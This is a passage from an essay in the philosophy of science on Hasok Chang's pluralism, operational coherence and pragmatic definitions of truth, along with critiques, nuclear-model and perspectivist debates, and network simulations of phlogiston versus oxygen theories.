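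Chang likes to explain pluralism with a joke. A teacher asks a boy why his composition "My Dog" is exactly the same as his brother's, and the boy answers that it's the same dog. Chang hopes people will one day laugh in the same way at the argument that each field must have one right theory because there is only one reality. A monist can laugh at the joke too, but still object that two honest compositions about one dog, though different, should not disagree about whether it has a tail. Much of Chang's later work is about such direct disagreements.

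### Practices instead of theories

Chang thinks philosophers leave out too much when they compare rival sciences by their theories, as most do. In *Active Knowledge*, the first chapter of the 2022 book, Chang points out that scientists know how to measure temperatures, sequence DNA and make new chemical elements, and that no list of true statements contains these skills. Even a statement is of little use to people who can't do anything with it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle contrasted the "museum-possession" of knowledge with its "workshop-possession", and Chang is interested in the second kind. Chang also agrees with Kuhn that scientists at turning points choose a whole paradigm, not just a theory.

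The basic unit in Chang's analysis is the epistemic activity. In 2012 Chang defined it as a more or less coherent set of mental or physical operations, with discernible rules, that people intend as a way of producing or improving knowledge. The 2022 definition adds assessing and using knowledge. Each activity has an inherent aim, which makes it the activity it is, and may have any number of external functions. For example, the inherent aim of lighting a match is to get it to burn. A chemist may light one to analyse an organic compound, and an arsonist to burn down a house.

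A system of practice is a coherent set of such activities, which people perform to achieve certain aims. Lavoisier's system included collecting gases, burning organic substances to analyse them, and weighing everything before and after a reaction. Its main aims were to find out what substances are made of, classify them and explain their reactions. Chang compares a system to football. A goalkeeper has one clear aim, but football as an institution has several, such as entertainment, profit and public health, and nobody can say which is *the* aim of football.

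Chang denies that the analysis ends in some simplest activities, as chemical analysis ends in elements. Weighing something on a balance, for example, involves making sure that the weights are correct, which is more complicated than the weighing itself. There is also no single right way to divide up what people do. Chang therefore treats activities and systems as deliberate simplifications, which we should judge by how much they help us understand. This seems sensible, but it means that the number of systems in a field depends partly on who is counting. A monist could describe the five systems Chang sees in nineteenth-century atomic chemistry as one system with five branches.

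### Active, normative and epistemic

Chang's full name for the doctrine, which Kusch quotes from the 2012 book, is "active normative epistemic pluralism".

Chang's 2012 doctrine is a form of pluralism because Chang calls for several systems of practice in each field. It is epistemic because it concerns ways of gaining knowledge, and someone can accept it without an opinion on Cartwright and Dupré's view that the world itself is disorderly. It is normative because Chang recommends having several systems, rather than just reporting that some fields have them, and thinks that a field with a single system is probably unhealthy and may need reform. It is active because Chang wants people to cultivate additional systems, by reviving old ones or inventing new ones, and not just tolerate existing ones.

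Kellert, Longino and Waters claimed only that nobody had proved monism, so undecided cases supported their position. Chang wants to change how scientists work, so he can't rely on undecided cases in the same way and has to show that the change would do some good.

Chang's slogan is "Many things go", a correction of Feyerabend's "anything goes". Several systems in a field may deserve support, but not merely because somebody believes in them.

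Kusch finds three general motives behind Chang's pluralism. One is humility. The world is inexhaustibly complex, so it is wise to approach it in more than one way. Chang borrows an image from Priestley, who compared knowledge to a circle of light whose boundary with the darkness grows as the circle does. Another motive is the failure of reductionism, since scientists keep finding smaller parts and wholes are sometimes simpler than their parts. Chang also argues that science is a kind of political community and that pluralism is good for such communities. This last argument is the least convincing. A democracy needs several parties largely because citizens want different things, whereas the chemists who disagreed about the formula of water mostly shared the goal of getting it right.

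### What a field gains by toleration

Chang's main argument is a list of seven benefits. Four of them require only that scientists leave each other's systems alone.

Tolerating several theories is a hedge against surprise. In the sixteenth century, everyday experience seemed to refute Copernicus. If the earth turns once a day, the ground at the equator moves at about 463 metres per second, so a ball that takes half a second to fall should land more than 200 metres from the person who dropped it. It lands at the person's feet, and Galileo had to invent new principles of motion to explain why. Chang takes this story from Feyerabend to show how reasonable Copernicus's opponents were. It supports toleration equally well, because astronomers who kept only the theory with the best evidence would have discarded Copernicus's theory, which later prevailed.

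Chang also puts the point in terms of probability. To take made-up numbers, suppose that theories A, B and C have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. An experiment then gives a result that had a 60% chance of occurring if C is true, but only a 2% chance if A or B is. By Bayes's rule, the probability of C is now

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 77%.

Scientists who had discarded C would be left with two theories that did badly. Chang recommends watching every theory whose probability is not negligible "for signs of life". But this defends only temporary pluralism, which a convergentist can accept.

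Scientists can also divide a domain between systems. Engineers use classical mechanics for bridges, and physicists use quantum mechanics for atoms. Chang thinks we should feel free to do this even if the theories contradict each other at a deep level. Convergentists can reply that quantum mechanics largely explains why classical mechanics works for bridges. Smart's imaginary astronomer used Ptolemy's system in the same spirit.

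The argument from different aims is harder to answer. Chang doubts that any one system could provide everything people want from science. Atomic chemists who wanted to know what a compound contained did best with weights alone, while those who wanted to know why it reacted needed an electrical theory. A complete theory of matter would not obviously remove this difference. A physicist who could calculate the behaviour of any molecule would still need a way to classify several million organic compounds, which the equations would not provide.

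Several systems can also satisfy a single aim, such as understanding. Chang wants to keep the versions of quantum mechanics developed by Heisenberg, Schrödinger, Dirac, Feynman and Bohm, even where they make the same predictions, because each gives a different insight. For example, Schrödinger described a wave that spreads through space, while Feynman added up contributions from every path a particle could take. The physicist Pierre Duhem complained that English physicists could understand nothing without a mechanical model, whereas French ones were content with formal mathematics. Chang replies that if the English are like that, they are entitled to a physics that satisfies them.

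Some of these versions are poor examples of pluralism, however. Physicists can translate Schrödinger's version into Heisenberg's without loss, so a monist will call them one theory in two notations. Bohm's version is a better example because it makes the same predictions as the usual theory but gives a different account of what exists, in which particles have definite positions at all times.

### What it gains by interaction

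The other three benefits arise when people who use different systems deal with each other.

Scientists may combine systems for a particular purpose. In Sandra Mitchell's example, biologists bring several models together to understand an ant colony, but Chang's favourite example is satellite positioning. A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Engineers use Newton's mechanics to keep the satellites in orbit and quantum mechanics to run the atomic clocks on board. They also need special and general relativity, because a clock in orbit gains about 38 microseconds a day on a clock on the ground, and light travels about 11 kilometres in that time. The user then gets walking directions on a map that treats the ground as flat.

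Newton's mechanics and the flat map are, as a convergentist will say, convenient approximations to relativity and a round earth, but this does not account for the whole example. As *Active Knowledge* points out, physicists have no unified theory of quantum mechanics and gravity. Engineers built the system without one, using each theory for a separate part, where the conflict between them makes no difference.

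People can also borrow from a system they reject, as Lavoisier did with Priestley's gas and Cavendish's water. Chang argues that Lavoisier's group might not have made these discoveries alone, even with enough time and money, because each system develops under constraints that may keep its followers from finding what they need. Lavoisier, for example, missed the water because his theory led him to look for an acid. This seems to me the best of the seven arguments, because it explains why giving the leading system more money would not have the same effect as having a rival.

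Finally, Chang thinks competition between systems changes the competitors by making it harder for them to be complacent or to get away with weak arguments, whereas philosophers usually treat it as a way to judge which system is doing better. One group's success can also draw attention to aims that another group has neglected, and even a failing system can remind people of something nobody has yet achieved. After Lavoisier, for example, phlogiston might have reminded chemists that they could no longer explain why metals are so alike.

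Hull's worry that pluralism would slow research applies here, since Fisher and Wright might have tried less hard if both had been content to disagree. Chang's doctrine can allow for this because it is about what a field should contain, not what each scientist should believe. Competition may even work best in a plural field whose members are mostly monists.

### Operational coherence

If "many things go" but not everything, Chang needs a way to tell good systems from bad ones without favouring one of them from the start. He rejects the obvious standard, truth in the sense of agreement between a theory and the world, because nobody can inspect the world apart from all human ways of dealing with it and then compare it with the theory.

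Chang's replacement is operational coherence, which *Active Knowledge* defines as "aim-oriented coordination". An activity is coherent when the people performing it coordinate their movements, thoughts, tools and surroundings in a way that makes sense for achieving their aim. For example, putting on trousers before shoes is coherent, but a greeting is incoherent if one colleague offers a hand while the other goes for a hug.

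Philosophers normally use "coherence" for beliefs that support one another, and critics object that a good novel could be coherent in that sense. Operational coherence is harder to achieve because agreement among people is not enough. Someone striking a match, for example, also needs it to light. An archer who misses once because of a gust of wind can carry on as before, but one who keeps missing for no apparent reason has to change something, such as their grip, their estimate of the distance or even the laws of mechanics they accept. Chang thinks all inquiry is a search for greater coherence, in which anything may be revised, including the aim.

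The agent does not have to be able to state the aim. Chang is willing to say that bees know how to collect nectar, and that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, knows how to play it.

### Truth and reality

Chang (2022), in *Truth*, uses this idea to define truth. On this definition, a proposition is true to the extent that people can rely on it in performing operationally coherent activities. This covers what Chang calls primary truth, and other propositions are true because they rest on primary truths. Chang (2016), in *Pragmatic Realism*, gives the example "Carbon has valency 4", which means that a carbon atom forms four bonds. Chemists relied on this statement to work out the structures of many molecules. They also found that they could replace the hydrogen in methane, CH4, with chlorine one atom at a time, exactly four times. Chang says that the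 statement's truth consists in successes like these.

Truth is therefore a matter of degree. A statement that people can rely on in many activities is truer than one that works in only a few. A successful activity can also involve a belief it doesn't need, and in 2016 Chang proposed testing for this by denying the belief and seeing whether the activity still works. James Clerk Maxwell used the idea of the ether, a substance supposed to fill all space, when he worked out his equations of electricity and magnetism. Physicists now solve the equations without believing in the ether, so the equations' success does not make it true that the ether exists.

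Chang treats reality similarly in *Reality* (2022), counting an entity as real to the extent that people can perform coherent activities by relying significantly on its existence and properties. The idea comes partly from Ian Hacking, who was persuaded that electrons are real when he learned that physicists could spray them onto things. Chang extended it to phlogiston in a 2017 talk, *If you can spray phlogiston, is it real?* Priestley thought he was moving phlogiston from inflammable air into the calx of lead, and he did get lead. On Chang's account, phlogiston is therefore real to some extent, and different systems may have different realities. This goes beyond his "epistemic" pluralism of 2012, which did not include claims about what exists.

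Chang also argues for pluralism from a premise accepted by realists who defend the miracle argument, that success is a sign of truth. Scientists succeed in several ways, such as being accurate, covering a wide range of phenomena or explaining things simply, and different theories do best in different respects. If every kind of success is a sign of truth, we must accept several theories as true, including some that conflict. Laudan's list of successful but rejected theories, which he used against realism, then becomes a list of further truths. Realists can reply that only some kinds of success are signs of truth, but they then have to say which, without simply picking the kinds at which today's theories do best.

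On Chang's account, apparently contradictory statements such as "A metal is a compound" and "A metal is an element" can both be true. Phlogistonists relied on the first when they turned calx into metal by heating it with something rich in phlogiston. Lavoisier's followers relied on the second when they weighed a metal, burned it and attributed the gain in weight to oxygen. Both activities were coherent, so by Chang's definition each statement is true to some extent within its own system. Nobody has to believe both at once, because no single activity relies on both. But the statements need not be equally true, since Lavoisier's followers could do more with theirs, and by 1791 a great deal more.

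### The objection from cell staining

El Mawas (2021), in *Probing 'operational coherence' in Hasok Chang's pragmatic realism*, argues that coherence is too weak for the role Chang gives it. Chang's paper *Operational Coherence as the Source of Truth* defines a coherent activity as one whose operations fit together harmoniously and which succeeds if other things are equal. Coherence does not guarantee success, since the wind may blow out a match that was struck perfectly. Nor is it necessary for success, since lightning may light a match that someone is merely holding. Chang accepts both points, but also says that people can verify coherence only by seeing whether the activity succeeds. El Mawas objects that it is then hard to see what coherence adds, or how it could explain the success.

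The more interesting example comes from biology, where researchers find the nucleus of a cell with a stain called DAPI, which glows blue under a fluorescence microscope. DAPI attaches to DNA at places rich in two of its four building blocks, A and T. A biologist who wrongly thought that it attaches to the membrane around the nucleus would still find the nucleus about 95% of the time, because a cell spends some 23 hours of its 24-hour cycle with its DNA packed inside the nucleus. The activity relies on a false belief, but it looks coherent and usually succeeds, so Chang's theory seems to make that belief true.

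As a repair, El Mawas proposes counting an activity as coherent only if it leads to its aim systematically, under conditions that support one another, and fits the rest of the system of practice. Biologists can then check the rival beliefs against other activities. Someone who thinks DAPI attaches to all DNA equally, for example, can try it on a stretch made mostly of the other two building blocks, C and G, where it fails. The repair removes contradictions within a system but allows them between systems, as Chang intends. El Mawas adds that the repair does not show that coherence is a better guide than truth in the traditional sense, because false or conflicting beliefs are warning signs on either view.

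Chang's 2022 definitions address part of this by making truth a matter of degree. He can say that the belief about the membrane is much less true than the belief about DNA, because the first supports one activity most of the time, while the second supports a whole laboratory's work. A realist will still object that the belief about the membrane is not true at all, since the stain does not attach to the membrane, and most biologists would probably agree.

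Chang has also given up the claim that coherence causes success. In *Pragmatic Realism* the two were "pretty much synonymous", but *Active Knowledge* describes coherence as design for success. People do what experience has taught them will probably work, so it is no surprise that it often does. This explains how an archer comes to shoot well, but not why one way of shooting works better than another, which is what defenders of the miracle argument wanted to know.

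A problem with the new version is that if coherence means an activity makes sense to the person doing it, any activity could count as coherent, because some people will find sense in anything. Dewulf (2026), in *Chang’s Hermeneutic Operational Coherence*, argues that Chang is vague about the limits on what can make sense, and suggests that they should come from the community and the history of each practice.

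### Incommensurable systems in joint use

Chang accepts that the rival systems can be incommensurable. Chang writes in the 2012 book that "by cultivating multiple incommensurable systems we stand to gain most knowledge", and repeats in the 2022 book that such systems can each contain truths. But Chang denies that incommensurability prevents people from comparing systems, borrowing from them or using them together. If it did, the last three benefits on the list would be unattainable.

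The distinction between an activity's aim and its functions helps to explain how this is possible. Lavoisier could repeat Priestley's experiment with the red calx of mercury, and get the same gas, without accepting Priestley's reason for doing it. The activity kept its inherent aim and acquired a new function in another system. (This depends on describing the activity neutrally. If its aim was to remove phlogiston from air, Lavoisier was doing something else.)

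Chang's definition of truth also suggests an answer to Davidson, who could make no sense of a scheme that is "largely true but not translatable". For Chang, a foreign science contains truths if its practitioners can rely on its statements to get things done, and an outsider may be able to learn this by joining in, without a translation. But the outsider still has to work out which statements the practitioners are relying on. This takes the kind of interpretation Kuhn expected from historians, and Davidson's point that interpreters must share a good deal with the people they interpret still stands.

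### What it would cost

The most practical objection to Chang's pluralism is that money and people are limited. Chang reasonably asks only for as many of the best systems "as we can afford to maintain", but a funding agency still has to decide whether its next researcher should join the leading approach or a neglected one.

The answer depends on how much the extra person would add. As a made-up example, take ten researchers and two approaches to a problem, of which at most one can work. The leading approach has an 80% chance of being the right one and its rival has a 15% chance. Suppose that each researcher who uses the right approach has an even chance of solving the problem, independently of the others. If all ten use the leading approach, the chance of a solution is

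0.8 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 80%.

If three of them move to the rival, it becomes

0.8 × (1 − 0.5⁷) + 0.15 × (1 − 0.5³) ≈ 92.5%.

Suppose ten people are working on the favoured approach and the last three add almost nothing. Moving those three to another approach then loses little. But if the problem takes all ten people working on one machine, splitting them up leaves no chance of solving it. The objection that pluralism takes too many resources is therefore serious for a field that depends on a single huge particle accelerator, but much less so for the bench chemistry that supplies most of Chang's examples.

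Chang also suggests that historians and philosophers of science could keep old systems alive with few resources. They can recover lost knowledge and extend it without getting in the way of specialists. Chang has done some of this work personally. In 1806 Charles Sylvester reported that a bit of zinc wire in a thin layer of silver nitrate solution grows a branching tree of silver. Chang repeated the experiment with copper wire and a clear plastic envelope, and says the result surprises many professional chemists. Still, reviving one experiment falls far short of preserving a system of practice. If knowledge is largely skill, as Chang believes, then somebody has to keep doing the old experiments as well as storing the books.

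Chang's principles do not require pluralists to keep flat-earth theory. Chang wants to keep the best systems and to watch theories whose probability is not negligible, and flat-earth theory is in neither group. It also fails the test of coherence. On the usual flat-earth map, which has the North Pole at the centre, Sydney and Santiago are over 25,000 kilometres apart, so the airliners that fly between them in about thirteen hours would have to travel much faster than sound. Assuming that the ground is flat still works for a street map, and satellite positioning uses the assumption for that purpose.

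Chang would not silence flat-earthers. *Realism* (Chang 2022) calls for inquiry to explore many directions with "no in-principle restrictions", and *Realism for Realistic People* criticises the assumption that anyone who disagrees with science must be misguided or malicious. For people who refuse to learn from experience at all, *Active Knowledge* recommends patience, arguing that condemning them has no effect and that the results of empirical science may eventually win them over.

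Chang's theory is less clear about when scientists may drop a system that once worked. An archer who keeps missing should stop shooting in the same way, which suggests that scientists should drop a system when its activities stop making sense and nobody can mend them. But Chang also wants to keep failing systems as reminders of aims that nobody has achieved. These ideas are compatible if scientists may drop a system once others achieve everything it was good for. By that rule, chemists could safely give up the formula HO for water in the 1860s, but nothing replaced phlogiston's explanation of why metals are alike until physicists understood electrons. Chang's list of benefits implies an even stronger case for keeping old systems, because it treats a second way of understanding the same thing as valuable in itself. There is then always some reason to keep an old system, and the decision depends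 only on the resources needed to maintain it.

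## Does pluralism slide into relativism or delayed unity?

Chang wants scientists to keep several systems in each field, but not just any systems. Critics doubt that this position is stable. Some think that a pluralist who accepts conflicting systems has become a relativist, for whom no set of standards is absolutely right. Others think that a pluralist who asks for good reasons to keep each system will end up waiting for the one true theory, as non-pluralists do.

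### Relativists who reject "anything goes"

Pluralists usually answer the charge of relativism by saying that they can tell good science from bad and relativists can't. Veigl (2020), in *Notes on a complicated relationship*, says that almost every book defending scientific pluralism makes this claim, and thinks it gets relativism wrong.

A relativist biologist can reject creationism as a bad theory because of the fossil record, and campaign to keep it out of schools. The biologist is a relativist because they also believe that this judgment depends on the standards of biology, and that no neutral argument could compel a creationist who trusts scripture more than fossils to accept it. Veigl adds that a relativist can't say that all systems are equally good, because that would require comparing them from a standpoint outside them all, and relativists deny that there is one.

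Kusch, who defends relativism, complains that pluralists who reject "anything goes" are attacking a strawman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy largely agrees and calls the boundary between pluralism and relativism "contested and muddy". Kusch describes Chang's general views as "fairly close" to his own and compares their dispute over phlogiston to a family quarrel.

Pluralists might say instead that they choose theories by their epistemic values, the qualities that make a theory good as knowledge. Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Longino's list begins with agreement with the data, which is much like Kuhn's accuracy, but then differs from his list. For example, Longino prefers novelty to consistency with accepted theories, and theories that posit many kinds of thing to theories that posit few. People who use different lists may keep different theories.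 Veigl argues that each side can defend its list only by appealing to what it already wants from science, so relativism has merely moved from the choice of theories to the choice of values.

### What the world contributes

Longino and Chang both reply that choosing values doesn't settle whether an approach works. Longino uses "conformation" for the various ways a representation can fit its object, such as being true, approximately right or similar in structure. The fit has to be good enough for people to deal successfully with the object. Longino also requires scientific communities to be open to criticism, so a dogmatic community does not produce knowledge just by meeting its own standards. Chang requires operational coherence, which an archer who keeps missing the target lacks.

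Ross thinks that neither reply keeps relativism out, because how good a fit has to be, and whether another community counts as open enough to criticism, both depend on what a community wants to do. Each community therefore fills in the content of the supposedly external standards for itself. Ross's example is Chang's remark that it isn't incoherent to take a sprained ankle to an acupuncturist instead of a hospital. Ross says we can examine whether acupuncture is a coherent practice, but we have no similar way to examine the values that lead someone to choose it.

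Ross is right that people have to choose the standard, but the world still determines whether a result meets it. A hiker may be happy to know their position to within a hundred metres, while a surveyor wants it to within a centimetre. Nature doesn't determine how much precision they should want, but once they have chosen, neither they nor their communities decide whether the reading is good enough. The constraints that Longino and Chang describe are therefore real, but they don't separate pluralists from relativists, because the relativist biologist can accept them too.

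Astrology is a harder test for pluralism than the hiker. If astrologers claim to predict events, they fail by any ordinary count of hits and misses. But they may say that a horoscope indicates tendencies, or that it is meant to help clients reflect on their lives, and many clients report that it does. A pluralist who wants to keep astrology out of astronomy departments then has to explain why the astronomers' understanding of "prediction" should prevail. In *Stance Pluralism, Scientology, and the Problem of Relativism*, Van der Merwe raises a similar objection to the philosopher Anjan Chakravartty, who allows several "stances" (bundles of values, aims and attitudes) towards what science says exists. Van der Merwe argues that this leaves no way to exclude the stances behind pseudo-sciences such as those found in Scientology.

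One answer is to look for benefits that people can recognise without sharing the stance that produced them. Bhakthavatsalam, in *Revisiting Stance Voluntarism*, argues that such benefits can justify a stance to outsiders, and that if several stances have them, we should encourage all of those stances. For example, a philosopher who refuses to believe in anything unobservable can still benefit from a drug that a chemist found by reasoning about the shapes of molecules. Ross's objection applies here as well, since people may disagree about what counts as a benefit. But nearly everyone wants to recover from infections, and a science policy doesn't need to persuade everyone.

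A monist has the same problem, because picking a single winner in each field also requires standards, and an astrologer can reject those too. Chang makes this point by telling pluralists to choose as a monist would and "just pick two winners at the end". How many systems to keep and what status our standards have are separate questions, and people can combine the answers freely. Veigl points out that a pluralist could believe one approach is absolutely the best and still keep others for their benefits. Conversely, a relativist could want only one theory in each field.

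Pluralism doesn't turn into relativism, although it doesn't rule relativism out. In practice, pluralists and relativists mostly disagree about policy. Veigl's example of a relativist is the sociologist David Bloor, who wants sociologists to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause, which is advice about how to study scientists. The pluralists Kellert, Longino and Waters also advise scientists themselves. Veigl reports that Chang's more recent complaint about relativism is only that it is "passive".

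Ross does identify a problem for pluralists that monists don't have. Pluralists have to say which conflicts between theories scientists may leave unresolved, whereas monists think scientists should eventually resolve them all. Neither Longino nor Chang gives a clear rule for deciding.

### Plurality as a stage

The simplest rule is that scientists may leave a conflict unresolved until they know enough to settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to the philosophers of science John Beatty (1987) and Philip Kitcher (1990). On their view, a community should keep several lines of research open until it can identify the right one. Sandra Mitchell calls this "competitive" pluralism. A convergentist can accept all of it.

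Kitcher later went further. In a 2011 passage that Ross quotes, he describes rival traditions that agree on which problems matter but rank them differently. These traditions may improve on every problem, he writes, "yet never completely converge". In car design, for example, a heavier car may protect its passengers better but use more fuel. If one company puts safety first and another puts fuel economy first, both companies' cars can become safer and more economical over fifty years and still differ.

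Van der Merwe thinks pluralism makes sense only as a means to unity. In *How pluralistic is pluralism really?*, he argues that we understand a subject by seeing how its parts fit together. Physicists once studied electricity and magnetism separately. Maxwell joined them in one theory, which also explained light, and in the twentieth century physicists joined that theory to the theory of the weak nuclear force. At each step they understood more than they had from the separate theories. (Gravity and the strong nuclear force are still not part of this unified theory.) Van der Merwe therefore recommends "opportunistic" pluralism, a term based on Feyerabend's description of his own method, in which scientists use many approaches in the short term for the sake of unity in the long term.

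Van der Merwe also argues that pluralists are already committed to unity, because they present pluralism as the single correct view of science and value diversity as a means to some further goal. Neither point shows that science should end in a single theory. A single view of science can hold that science needs many theories, and a single goal may require several methods. Even Feyerabend's long-term goal, as van der Merwe describes it, was freedom or democracy, not a final theory. The examples from physics are much better evidence because they show what scientists gained by unifying, but they come from the part of science where unification has gone best.

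Ross's alternative to pluralism, "methodological monism", also allows for long periods of plurality. Ross thinks that scientists have to aim at a single truth, because otherwise they would have no reason to treat a disagreement as a problem. But on this view, a field may move back and forth between separate communities, rival approaches and unity, and nothing guarantees that it will reach unity or stay there. Ross and Chang differ on what scientists should do, but an observer might find it hard to tell a field run on Ross's principles from one run on Chang's.

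Mitchell's "integrative" pluralism is a third possibility. In research on protein structure, for example, physicists study the forces on a protein's atoms, chemists study its chemical structure, and biologists study how cells make it and what it does in them. Each group's results limit what the others can conclude but don't settle it. Biologists who want to know how a protein works may therefore need all three kinds of model. They don't replace the three with one afterwards, and may combine them differently for the next question.

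This view is one of the "modest" pluralisms that Kellert, Longino and Waters found hard to tell from monism. It assumes less than they suggest, since models can fit together for one purpose without forming a complete account. But it still requires the models to be consistent on everything that matters for that purpose, and some models are not.

### Two pictures of the atomic nucleus

The philosopher Margaret Morrison calls this the problem of inconsistent models. Several models of turbulent flow make different mathematical simplifications, but each adds some useful information. Models of the atomic nucleus are more troublesome, because they make conflicting assumptions about the same particles.

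A nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, together called nucleons, which attract each other strongly at very short distances. In the liquid-drop model they jostle one another like molecules in a drop of water. Take a nucleus with *A* nucleons, of which *Z* are protons, and let *r* be the cube root of *A*, which is proportional to the radius of the nucleus. The energy needed to pull it completely apart, in millions of electronvolts (MeV), is roughly

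*B* = 15.75*A* − 17.8*r*² − 0.711*Z*²/*r* − 23.7(*A* − 2*Z*)²/*A*.

The first term represents the attraction between neighbours. The second corrects for nucleons at the surface, which have fewer neighbours, and the third corrects for the electrical repulsion between protons. The last corrects for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons, and it comes from quantum mechanics, not from the picture of a drop. Physicists chose the four coefficients to fit measurements of nuclei.

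For uranium-238, the formula gives 1,803 MeV, and the measured value is about 1,802. The model also explains why a uranium nucleus can split, since a drop that stretches far enough breaks in two. But for lead-208, the formula gives 1,624 MeV, and the measured value is 1,636. The 12 MeV difference is less than 1% of the total, but it is more than the roughly 7 MeV needed to pull a neutron out of this nucleus, so lead-208 is noticeably more stable than the model predicts.

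Lead-208 has 82 protons and 126 neutrons. Nuclei are unusually stable when they have 2, 8, 20, 28, 50 or 82 of either kind of nucleon, or 126 neutrons. The shell model explains these "magic numbers" by assuming that each nucleon moves almost freely through the nucleus on its own orbit, as electrons do in an atom. The magic numbers are those that fill a set of orbits completely. But a nucleon doesn't move almost freely if it constantly bumps into its neighbours. If the two models describe the same nucleus, at least one of them is wrong about what its particles are doing.

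### The perspectivist answer

Ronald Giere and Michela Massimi have tried to accommodate such models with perspectivism, the view that scientific knowledge always comes from some human point of view. Perspectival realists want to say both that science tells us about the real world and that scientists know it from a particular place in history and culture. Ashton (2020), in *Scientific Perspectives, Feminist Standpoints, and Non-Silly Relativism*, describes this as a search for a middle ground between absolutist and relativist pictures of science.

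Giere's main comparison, as Ross recounts it, is with colour vision. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor, but some people see only light and dark. A rug that looks red and green to the first group may look uniform to the second. Neither group is wrong, and they don't contradict each other, because each reports how the rug looks to its kind of eye. People within each group can still make mistakes. Giere says the same of telescopes. A visible-light telescope and an infrared telescope produce different pictures of the Milky Way, and in his view the Milky Way has no look that is independent of every instrument.

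The comparison works well for instruments but less well for models. Whether a neutron bumps into its neighbours isn't about how the neutron looks to anyone. Stéphanie Ruphy found the same difficulty with models of the Milky Way. We can't photograph our galaxy from outside, so astronomers infer its overall shape with computer models. Ruphy reports that the two most popular models fit the available data extremely well but disagree about the galaxy's main parts. If both models are perspectives on one galaxy, they conflict. Ruphy therefore suggests that each model represents an imaginary galaxy that resembles ours in some respects.

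This removes the contradiction, but we then learn less about the Milky Way from the models. Morrison has a similar worry about perspectivism, that it is hard to explain what we learn from inconsistent models unless we treat them as mere instruments for prediction, which a realist doesn't want to do. Massimi answered in 2018 that many models have an exploratory purpose. Physicists looking for new particles, for example, may use a model to work out what could exist and where to look for it. They can use two models to explore incompatible possibilities without either model being a false description. This is a good account of models at the frontier of research, but physicists use the drop and shell models for nuclei they have already measured.

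Physicists have done much to remove the conflict. Two neutrons can't occupy the same quantum state, and in an ordinary nucleus the low-energy states are already full. Colliding nucleons therefore usually have no free state to move into, so they move almost freely even though the force between them is strong. In the 1950s Aage Bohr and Ben Mottelson developed a model in which nucleons move in shells inside a nucleus that can also rotate and vibrate as a whole. The case is therefore less hard than it first appears. It supports Mitchell, since physicists integrated the two pictures and still use the drop formula where it is good enough, but it gives little support to people who expect the inconsistency to last.

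### Simulated communities

Historical cases don't show what would have happened if the scientists had behaved differently, so some philosophers build simple computer models of scientific communities and run them many times.

Kevin Zollman published one of the best-known models in 2010, in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*. Simulated scientists choose between two methods, one of which is better. Each scientist uses the method that seems best so far, sees how often it works, and learns the results of the scientists they are connected to. Zollman found that a community in which everyone learns everyone else's results settles on a method faster than a less connected one, but is more likely to settle on the worse method.

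Suppose, for example, that an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%. In a ten-patient trial of the new treatment, four or fewer patients will recover about one time in six. If everyone hears this result and returns to the old treatment, nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. But if three groups each run such a trial before hearing from the others, all three will get such a poor result only about one time in 200.

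Zollman's real-world example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in the human stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. If a few stubborn researchers had kept pursuing the idea in the 1950s, it might have been confirmed decades earlier. In Zollman's simulations, stubbornness and poor communication each help, but together they can keep a community divided for too long. The diversity has to be transient, so the model supports Beatty and the early Kitcher rather than Chang.

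Zollman's scientists compare methods and don't have theories in any rich sense. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) built a model whose agents do have such theories, taken from the dispute over combustion. Each agent observes how far something burns, how much gas it takes up and how its mass changes. The phlogiston theory initially predicts that the mass will fall by one unit, and the oxygen theory predicts that it will rise by one. Both predict the same amount of burning and gas uptake.

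A "pluralist" agent keeps both theories and has two kinds of belief. One kind is about what each theory predicts, and it changes with experience, so an agent can adjust the phlogiston theory to allow for some gain in mass. The other is about which theory to favour. Let *z* be the logarithm of the odds that an agent gives to oxygen over phlogiston. If the agents tell each other which theory they favour, then after each observation

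new *z* = 0.98 × own *z* + 0.02 × the group's average *z* + *s*,

where *s* measures how much better the oxygen theory predicted the observation. If they keep this to themselves, *s* is simply added to the agent's own *z*. A "monist" agent has only one set of estimates and no *z* at all.

In the first experiment, 16 agents see everything. The mass falls for 80 rounds and then starts to rise. (In real life, metals gained weight all along, and the chemists' evidence changed.) The agents favour phlogiston at first, become unsure once the mass starts rising, and eventually settle on oxygen. Hallgren and colleagues compare the period of doubt to a crisis in science. Monist agents would only revise their estimates of the mass, without showing any change of explanation.

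In the second experiment the mass rises from the start, but eight agents see only the gas and eight see only the mass. When they share their predictions but not their preferences, the mass observers favour oxygen and the gas observers favour phlogiston. The gas observers probably favour phlogiston because the theory, as set up here, happens to predict the uptake of gas slightly more precisely. When the agents also share which theory they favour, both groups choose oxygen.

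The third experiment has 24 agents. After the mass begins to rise, four still see everything and 20 get only very weak evidence about gas and mass. The researchers ran it with four kinds of communication:

| What the agents share | Do the 20 switch to oxygen within the 600 rounds? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No, though they move slowly towards it |
| What each theory predicts | No, and they move even more slowly |
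| Which theory they favour | Yes |
| Both | Yes, sooner, and they predict better |

In the second row, more information surprisingly made the agents slower to change their minds, probably because the four well-informed agents were passing on improved versions of both theories. The others could use these to repair the phlogiston theory, which then predicted the new evidence fairly well and lost little support. Real phlogistonists did something similar when they accepted that a metal takes in air as well as losing phlogiston.

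The experiment shows how a change of theory can spread, but the 20 agents switched mainly because better-informed agents had. That was reasonable here, as it was for the German chemists who came to trust Hermbstädt's experiments. If the four had been wrong, though, their mistake would presumably have spread the same way, and Zollman's model shows how harmful that can be.

Hallgren and colleagues conclude only that models of science need agents who can hold rival theories, which is weaker than saying that science needs lasting rivals. Their agents can't invent theories or choose experiments. Both theories stay available throughout, so the study doesn't test whether it is worth keeping a theory that most people have stopped favouring, which is Chang's main recommendation. The agents also agree on what all the terms mean, so they have none of the translation problems that worried Kuhn.

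### Slow convergence or lasting plurality

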